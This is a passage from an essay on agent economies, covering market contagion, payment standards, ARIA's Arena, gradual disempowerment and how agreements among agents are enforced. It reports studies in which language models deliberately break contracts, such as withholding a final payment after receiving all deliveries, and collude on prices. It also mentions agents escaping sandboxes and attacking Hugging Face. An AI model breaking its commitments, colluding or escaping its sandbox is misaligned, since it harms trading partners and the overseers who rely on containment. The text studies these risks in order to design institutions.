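### How good is the comparison?

The crash supports the claims that programs in an agent economy can each follow sensible rules and still produce a result none of their owners wanted, and that a failure can spread to another market through traders who profit from linking the two. A boundary between the agent and human economies may therefore not contain a failure if people can profit by trading across it. If agent credits became cheaper than the goods they could buy, someone would profit from the difference, and their trades would spread the fall in prices across the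 boundary.

The remedies may not transfer as well. All E-mini trading went through one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Agents will deal with one another across many platforms, some of them through private messages, so no single operator could pause them all. Pausing one platform would leave the others running, just as some shares kept falling in 2010 after the E-mini had begun to recover. The exchanges could also cancel trades at absurd prices that evening, but if an agent reveals a secret or orders a meal that a customer then eats, nobody can undo it.

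Buyers also returned in 2010 because they had a good idea of what large companies were worth. A new kind of agent service may have no track record to judge its value by, so buyers might not be able to tell whether a sudden fall in its price was an error or a correction. However, an agent based on a language model might notice that a price of one cent makes no sense, which the fund's selling program could not do. It is unknown whether such agents would keep trading sensibly in a crisis, and if many of them ran on the same model, they might all leave the market at the same time.

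The crash is also better evidence that failures spread quickly between closely linked markets than that they cause lasting harm. Share indexes were already down by over 4% when the sudden plunge began, and they closed about 3% down. Some people lost money, and many lost confidence, but the crash did not cause a recession. The size of an agent economy and people's dependence on it are better guides to how much damage it could do.

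### Why each company would connect its agents

Even a well-designed boundary works only if most people respect it. Tomašev and colleagues call the boundary's permeability a collective property because it results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it. Changing it is therefore a collective action problem, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off.

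Suppose 100 companies use agents, and each could earn an extra €1 million a year by connecting its agents directly to ordinary banks and suppliers. Each connection also makes a serious crash more likely or more damaging, which costs each of the 100 companies €20,000 a year on average.

| Who connects | Yearly result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No company gains or loses |
| One company | It gains €980,000 and every other company loses €20,000 |
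| All 100 | Each earns €1 million, suffers €2 million in damage and loses €1 million overall |

A company is €980,000 better off if it connects, whatever the others do. In this 100-player prisoner's dilemma, all the companies therefore connect, and all end up worse off than if none had.

The result depends on the size of the damage. If each connection cost every company only €5,000, connecting them all would leave each €500,000 better off, and a strict boundary would be a mistake for them. Connecting could still be wrong because households also suffer in a crash, and even a perfect agreement among companies would not include them.

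Users face the same temptation, because giving an agent a credit card saves them the trouble of buying credits and adds only slightly to the danger for everyone else. Countries may also compete, since one with a strict boundary could lose business to one without.

Societies do solve problems like keeping an agent economy separate from the human one. If a few banks and card networks handled most of the agents' payments, a regulator would not need to persuade every company. It could require those few to label payments by agents and limit how much an agent may spend in an hour. This becomes easier as fewer companies handle agents' payments, but those companies would also gain great power over the market.

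### Money that agents already use

The payment systems that companies have launched so far follow the open pattern. The x402 payment standard mainly uses stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a constant value in an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, also covers bank cards. In the same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe began letting users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. None of these systems gives agents a separate currency with a controlled exchange.

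This fits the prediction that agent economies will be open by default, but a launch doesn't show how much people use a system. A large number of payments may also mean little, since a million payments of a tenth of a cent total only €1,000. More useful measures for contagion are the share of all spending that agents control, how much of that spending happens without a person's approval, and how many businesses would stop working if the agents stopped.

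A budget can also serve as a boundary. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded real belongings, but each could spend only $100, so the 69 participants could not have lost more than $6,900 in cash in total. Such a cap works well for a trial among colleagues but is less useful for a company whose agents have to make large purchases, such as steel.

Tomašev and colleagues complicate the separation by recommending open standards that would let any agent find, understand and pay any other. They want to stop large platforms from trapping users inside closed systems. But closed systems also limit the damage from failures, and a common standard makes it easier for a fraud or a panic to spread. Separate currencies might partly reconcile openness with containment, because agents could then communicate through a common standard without sharing a currency.

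### A small economy built on purpose

ARIA, the British research funder, is building an agent economy connected to the human one. The ARIA Arena will be a physical space in the United Kingdom where agents run organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses.

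ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (March 2026) set aside about £10 million for the Arena over three years and scheduled its launch for October. It described an arena that would start as digital and might later include robots and other machines. ARIA has published an initial specification and now expects the Arena to go live in early 2027. It is building the Arena with three partners, including Andon Labs, which also runs a simulated market where agents compete to operate vending machines.

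The March plan would give each agent one score for completing its tasks and another for obeying its security rules, such as not leaking data. ARIA explains that an agent that never deals with anyone is perfectly secure and essentially useless. A sealed economy has the same problem. Plotting the two scores against each other would show how much usefulness an agent gives up for each improvement in security. It might also show that better tools can improve both.

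ARIA lists agents breaking out of their sandbox among the threats to the Arena itself, along with people who create many false identities to climb the rankings. The concern about escape is reasonable, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also supposed to be working in isolation.

The Arena should provide much better evidence about fraud, leaks and attacks than a simulation would, because red teams will have money at stake. ARIA planned prizes of £250,000 a quarter and a grand prize of £1 million each season, and wants to release the transcripts eventually. The Arena will provide less evidence about contagion, because a few organisations selling products from one site can't cause a recession, and the proposed scores do not measure effects on customers, competitors or workers outside. It also won't test the collective action problem, because the organisers set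 the rules and teams must accept them to take part. Even if the Arena shows that a controlled boundary is possible, it won't show whether companies would choose to stay behind one.

### Losing influence without a crash

All these safeguards are designed for sudden failures. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower danger that no circuit breaker would detect. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, fight, vote and create. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less need to serve people, who may gradually lose their influence.

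Suppose, for example, that a government raises €100 billion a year in tax, of which €70 billion depends on people working. If everyone stopped work for a month, it would lose about €5.8 billion, so it has a strong reason to listen to workers and to keep them healthy and educated. If agents later do most of the work and only €10 billion depends on people, the same strike would cost it about €0.8 billion. Even if the law and the right to vote are unchanged, the government then has a weaker financial reason to respect them.

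People could lose influence even if every agent obeyed. A company's agents would cut its wage bill, a ministry's agents would process claims at lower cost, and a newspaper's agents would write what attracted most readers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these changes would reinforce one another, because wealth shapes politics and culture, which in turn determine who can become wealthy. They think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

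A boundary between the agent and human economies offers little protection against effects on jobs and political influence, because it can hardly regulate either channel. Even with a perfect currency exchange between the two economies, the agent economy could still supply most of a government's taxes.

### Is the loss of influence avoidable?

One reply is that some people already have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies are careful not to offend them. However, pensioners live among workers who care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Their influence may depend on living in a society that still needs most adults to work.

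A second reply is that people can own what replaces them. Shares in companies that use agents, or a public fund that pays everyone a dividend, could provide income and some control after wages have fallen. This reply answers the economic part of the argument better than the political part, because owners still need a government that protects their property. It is stronger if ownership becomes widespread before people's work loses its value, while they still have the power to insist on it.

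Loyal agents could also make citizens more powerful. Krier hopes these agents will take part in public deliberation on people's behalf, and they could read every budget and planning decision that affects their users. But companies and ministries would have such agents too, probably with more computing power. Whether ordinary people gained influence would depend partly on which decisions the law reserved for them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some domains may always need human decisions.

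Oil provides a partial test of this argument, because it lets a government fund itself from something other than its citizens' work. Many governments with large oil revenues are unresponsive to their people, as the argument predicts. Norway is an exception, and it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests strong institutions can survive a loss of citizens' economic leverage, especially if the institutions were there first. But Norway's government still needs people to staff its hospitals, courts and army. Agents might eventually do that work too, and no country has yet tested its institutions under those conditions.

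## Who enforces agreements and rules among agents?

Enforcement is whatever leaves a party worse off for breaking an agreement or rule than for keeping it, and every version of the optimistic case depends on it. In Krier's example, the delivery company has to pay the fee for using the street. The market that Tomašev and colleagues describe needs someone to exclude agents that break its rules. Trade between people and agents with their own goals keeps the peace only if courts make cheating unprofitable.

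### Do agents keep their word?

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep contracts when nothing forces them to. In the main setting, a customer's payments alternated with a caterer's deliveries over 11 weeks. In most versions, ingredient prices varied and some supplies spoiled. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol 180 ready-made contracts and paired each model with a program that kept its side unless the model broke the contract.

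The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the meals. The models were no more reliable when contracts were easier to fulfil. A preliminary AI-assisted analysis of their reasoning classified about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

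These agents were following their instructions, which were to maximise their own gain. When the researchers told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But keeping contracts made the agents less profitable. An owner who profits from breaches has little reason to add such an instruction, so Sajja and colleagues conclude that an agent economy will need real institutions to make agents comply.

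### When future deals are enough

The prospect of future business can sometimes replace an enforcer. In the hotel-room dilemma, where partners never again deliver to an agent that has cheated, honesty was worthwhile if the chance of another deal was at least 50%. More generally, δ, the weight on the next deal, must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. This weight reflects both the chance of another deal and how much the agent cares about the future.

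The calculation assumes that partners always recognise a cheat. Suppose they do so only with probability *q*, and that a cheat they fail to recognise starts afresh with a clean record. Game theorists write *T* for the payoff from cheating a partner that delivers (5), *R* for the payoff when both deliver (3) and *P* for the payoff when neither does (1). Cheating once gains *T* − *R* immediately. If partners recognise the cheat, it loses *R* − *P* in every later deal, and the weights on all those deals add up to δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is therefore worthwhile if

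δ*q*(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*).

At a δ of 0.6, partners must recognise a cheat at least two times in three. At 0.9, one time in nine is enough.

This is why it matters how easily an agent can get a new identity. A shopkeeper who cheats the neighbours can't easily take on a new identity, but an agent's owner may be able to open a new account in seconds. If a new account always lets the agent escape its record of cheating, *q* is zero, and the prospect of future business gives it no reason to be honest.

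Charging for new identities would help. Suppose a cheat always escapes recognition but must pay *c* points for a new identity before its next deal. Cheating then gains 2 points now and costs δ*c* later. At a δ of 0.6, a price of 3.4 points makes cheating unprofitable. But honest newcomers would have to pay this too, and it is more than the profit from one honest deal. A refundable deposit would be fairer to them, but it would still keep out anyone who couldn't raise the money, and someone would have to hold the deposits and decide which agents lose them.

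### Tools for identity, payment and punishment

Developers and governments can use several tools to identify agents and make breaches costly. A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder controls with a secret cryptographic key, without a central registry. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement that others can check, such as a bank's confirmation that an agent acts for a certain company. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that moves deposited money when certain conditions are met.

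| Tool | What it enforces or proves | Whom users must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised identifier | The same key-holder has returned | The network that keeps the record | The holder creates a new identifier, or someone steals the key |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer vouches for a fact | The issuer | The issuer is careless, or the fact changes |
| Proof of personhood | Each account belongs to a different person | Whoever checks the people | People rent out their accounts |
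| Reputation | Cheats lose future business | Those who write and store the ratings | Ratings are false, or the cheat wants no more business |
| Escrow | The money is there if the seller delivers | The holder, and whoever judges the delivery | The parties disagree about quality |
| Smart contract | Deposits move as the code specifies | The programmers, the network and the source of any outside facts | The code has a bug, or the facts are wrong |
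| Exclusion | Cheats can't trade on the platform | The platform's operator | The cheat moves elsewhere, or the operator bans a rival |
| Courts | The loser pays compensation | Judges and the state | The case costs more than it is worth, or the loser is abroad |

Identifiers and credentials make reputation and exclusion more effective by raising *q*, but they don't impose penalties themselves. An identifier alone helps little because its holder can create another, so it helps most when paired with a credential that is hard to obtain twice. Proof of personhood limits each person to one account, but a trading partner can't use it to judge how honest that person is.

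Escrow would have prevented the catering customer from withholding its last payment. Krier suggests automated escrow and reputation for deals too small to justify a lawsuit. For example, if a truck's owner promises a street's residents €12, software could collect the money before the truck enters. Escrow is less useful in disputes about the quality of the food, which a person has to judge by tasting it.

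### Which mechanisms made agents cooperate?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of sustaining cooperation on the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, and all the models played against one another in four games. Apart from the prisoner's dilemma, these were:

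- **Public goods:** three players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits all of them.
- **Trust:** one player decides whether to invest, and the other whether to share the returns.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

The researchers added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent history. In one version, they also saw the history of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players could let a mediator with a published plan choose for them. The mediator might, for example, cooperate only if every player had delegated to it. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions.

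A contract can change which choice is best. In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both accept a contract under which a player that defects alone pays the other 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the other with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

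The table gives the average results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' history | 0.23 | – |
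| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition made cooperation almost universal when there was repetition, mediation or contracts, but without any such mechanism, it made cooperation even rarer than it already was. This supports the earlier conclusion that competition can favour cooperative agents if institutions make cooperation profitable.

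The poor results for reputation count against relying on it in markets of strangers. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation could in principle sustain full cooperation in these games if players saw enough history and were likely enough to play again. But the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, which is the reverse of what the inequality predicts. The inequality shows when honesty is profitable, but it does not reliably predict what current models will do.

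Mediation and contracts did well partly because the experiment provided a perfect enforcer. The software carried out the mediator's plan and made every payment, and no player could bribe it or hide actions from it. Repetition needs no such enforcer, so its score of 0.99 after selection is perhaps more encouraging. The averages are also imprecise, because they cover only four games and the mechanisms worked better in some than in others. This imprecision could explain the gap between contracts and mediation, but not the much larger gap between contracts and no mechanism.

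### Contracts in code and contracts in words

The form of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square used up a chip of the same colour. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needed the other's chips.

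Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but on average they failed to keep 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. When the players instead negotiated a contract that software turned into code and carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

In another version, the contract remained an ordinary conversation, and an AI judge decided at each move whether it applied. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with a contract in code. The difference between the two kinds of contract came from the players' behavior rather than the judge's decisions. Both kinds covered about 2.6 of the 4 squares the players needed in total. With code, the players made up the difference through further trades,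 but with a contract in words they tended to assume that it already covered what they needed. Most of the six models were small or are now old, so newer ones may avoid this mistake.

A reliable enforcer also enforces bad contracts. In Sajja and colleagues' experiment, models negotiating their own catering contracts reached agreement in 159 of 162 cases, but about 15% of the agreements were not expected to benefit both sides. Without prompting, the models did not include clauses for events such as a failed delivery. A human judge might excuse a caterer whose ingredients had spoiled, but code allows only the exceptions written into it. In Wyse and colleagues' game, a player that couldn't supply a chip it had promised under a coded contract lost its entire score.

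In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes an ARIA-funded project in which two agents negotiated an agreement, wrote it as a smart contract and placed it on a blockchain. Marro's claim that such systems "cannot be undermined" is too strong. A blockchain can make it very hard to change a contract or block a payment, but it can't verify whether, for example, a caterer delivered edible food. Someone has to report that, and a dishonest report leads to the wrong payment. The code also can't move money that the parties haven't deposited.

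ARIA wants agents to make contracts without a platform in between, using secure hardware or cryptography. It acknowledges that secure hardware is practical today but gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, which is still impractical for many uses. Instead of trusting a platform, agents would have to trust the chip's manufacturer or, with cryptography, the mathematics and the people who programmed it.

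### Rules that nobody designed

Agents might also develop their own rules. Krier cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that successfully manage fisheries and forests under intricate local rules. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models shared resources such as a fishery. All but the most capable models of the time usually exhausted the resources, and groups did better when they could talk.

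Later models have not become more cooperative by default. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models trained to reason step by step cooperated less and took more advantage of others' contributions. In the team's own games without a mechanism, recent models defected nearly all the time, with or without such reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

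Moltbook, the social network for agents, is a larger but less controlled test. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that a study by Yee and Sharma found emerging norms and specialised roles there. About 90,000 of the more than 770,000 registered agents were active during the study, and only 6.7% of their attempts to complete tasks together succeeded. Since users may have prompted much of this behaviour, it is weak evidence that agents create norms on their own. Even where a norm exists, it restrains cheats only if others punish those who break it.

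Ruan examined the wider network around OpenClaw, the software that many of these agents use. Drawing on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, he listed 64 functions that a lasting society needs, from settling disputes to passing on values. Public evidence suggested that OpenClaw's network had at most 19% of them, mostly technical infrastructure, and that nothing coordinated them. The percentage depends on yes-or-no judgements and a theory that many sociologists dispute, so its precision is misleading. But Ruan also lists concrete failures that the agents' spontaneous norms did not prevent. Attackers published 1,184 malicious add-ons for agents, and a breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access keys.

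### Breaking up agreements that harm the public

Sometimes an enforcer has to stop agents from keeping their promises to one another, as when sellers collude to keep prices high. These sellers also face a repeated dilemma, and the same inequality applies. *T* is a seller's profit from undercutting the others, *R* is its profit while prices stay high, and *P* is its profit in a price war. Stable identities and long relationships help cartels as well as honest traders.

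*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines which human measures against collusion could work on agents.

Sanctions have reduced collusion in simulations. Idowu and colleagues describe a study by Chica and others in which pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty increased, collusion fell almost to zero. But Chica's team wrote the penalty into the programs' learning rule, which a regulator usually can't do to a company's agent. A regulator can suspend an agent, restrict its tools or ban it from a market, but the agent's owner may change the model slightly and register it as new.

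If price-fixing earns €1 million and regulators catch one case in five, the fine must exceed €5 million to make it unprofitable. An agent with €10,000 in its account cannot pay that, and losing the €10,000 would not deter it, so the fine has to be charged to its owner.

Leniency programs turn the members of a cartel against one another by rewarding the first to confess. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Banerjee has proposed a version for pricing agents. If one agent cuts its price and the others retaliate with even lower prices, the platform compensates the first agent for its lost revenue. Agents then no longer keep prices high for fear of retaliation. If the scheme works, prices fall at once and the platform never has to pay.

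Leniency for those who confess is harder to apply to agents than fines are. An agent that has learned to charge high prices without any agreement may have nothing to confess. Agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Confessing is also less attractive if the owner can delete the guilty agent and start again.

Monitoring is easier to apply to agents, because they can leave complete records of their messages and actions. But investigators may struggle to tell whether agents are conspiring or are copies of one model that react to the same news in the same way.

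Market design avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require proof of guilt. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others before they can respond. New competitors help too. In France, three mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012. Idowu and colleagues cite research by Keppo and others showing that language model agents collude less when there are more of them and when they run on different algorithms.

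The authors also suggest giving agents new pseudonyms regularly so that they can't form stable partnerships. This conflicts with the need for reputation, because customers would no longer know which sellers had cheated. A market could reduce the conflict by revealing identities to the regulator but not to rival sellers. A credential could then show customers that a seller had fulfilled 98% of its orders without identifying the seller, although in a market with only three sellers, rivals might still guess who it was.

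### Who pays when an agent breaks a contract?

Most of these tools eventually depend on a court, because a deposit or a good reputation may be worth less than the harm an agent can do. In Krier's proposal, the state gives up much of its detailed regulation and becomes a "framework guarantor". If a delivery company's agent agrees to a fee and the company refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it pay.

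In many countries, the company or person using an agent is normally the party to the contracts it forms, a rule that predates today's agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach to responsibility in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

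These rules usually give an injured party someone to sue, but they don't settle how the loss should be shared. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a bicycle for at most €200, but the agent agrees to pay €2,000. The seller knew nothing about the limit and expects payment. If the purchase binds the user, they may try to recover the money from the agent's provider, and the provider may blame the developer of the underlying model. Who bears the loss can depend on the wording of their contracts, consumer law and whether the seller should have noticed the mistake.

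Krier accepts that the law needs updating to divide responsibility among the companies involved and to deal with offences that require intent. Ruan adds that some provisions in current AI rules assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal. An agent may have neither if someone in one country runs it on a server in another and later transfers it to a new owner. A court's judgment is hard to enforce if nobody can find the owner, which is another reason to link agents' identifiers to legal persons.

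### Who enforces rules against the strongest party?

A court can enforce a contract between two companies because the state is stronger than both, but no stronger body can enforce a promise by the state itself. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls this the problem of the political Coase theorem. Coase's argument suggests that rulers and citizens should be able to bargain to an efficient result, but rulers cannot credibly promise not to misuse their power later.

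Suppose a government could gain €6 billion by seizing the money held in an agent market, and the market's users would pay up to €10 billion to be sure it never does. If they paid €8 billion for a binding promise, each side would gain €2 billion. But if no one can enforce the promise, the government could take the €8 billion and still seize the money in the market. The users can foresee this, so they don't pay. Agents could negotiate the deal in a second, but that wouldn't make the promise more believable.

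Governments keep many promises, partly because they expect to need people's cooperation again. They can't escape recognition by changing their names, so *q* is close to 1 in the inequality. With a δ of 0.9 and a gain of 2 from breaking a promise, a government does better to keep it if it would lose at least 0.22 per round without people's cooperation. If agents do most of the work and pay most of the taxes, that loss could fall below 0.22, and the government would no longer have this reason to keep the promise.

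Krier calls this a tricky problem and suggests two ways to counter it. Public records of agents' deals would make it harder to secretly take something that has a known price and owner. AI could also audit public spending, detect corruption and monitor whether companies have captured their regulators, which would strengthen the institutions that restrain governments.

These measures would work best against officials who want to hide what they are doing. An automated audit might reveal that a minister awarded a contract to a relative, and a court or parliament could then act. Transparency does much less against a government that breaks its promises openly and controls the courts. Such a government could also switch off the auditing software or use it against its opponents.

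Automation may remove a restraint on rulers, who have always needed officials, police and soldiers to carry out their orders, because some of those people refuse. Krier expects the state to become gradually more automated. If its AI agents obey whoever controls them, a ruler will need fewer people's consent. Agents could instead be designed to refuse unlawful orders, but then someone must decide what is lawful and prevent the ruler from retraining them.

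Smart contracts offer only partial protection. If thousands of computers in many countries keep a record, no single government can easily change it. But a government can still arrest the people who run the computers on its territory, forbid banks to exchange the currency, or occupy a house no matter who is recorded as its owner.

Powerful companies raise a similar problem. A platform that identifies agents, holds their deposits and judges their disputes can break its own rules if its users have nowhere else to go. A state can restrain such a company only while the state remains independent of it. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating those who run agents from those who monitor them, and adding outside audits. For the strongest parties, this separation has to include control of the money, the computers and the police, since an auditor can't enforce anything against a party that controls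 all three.
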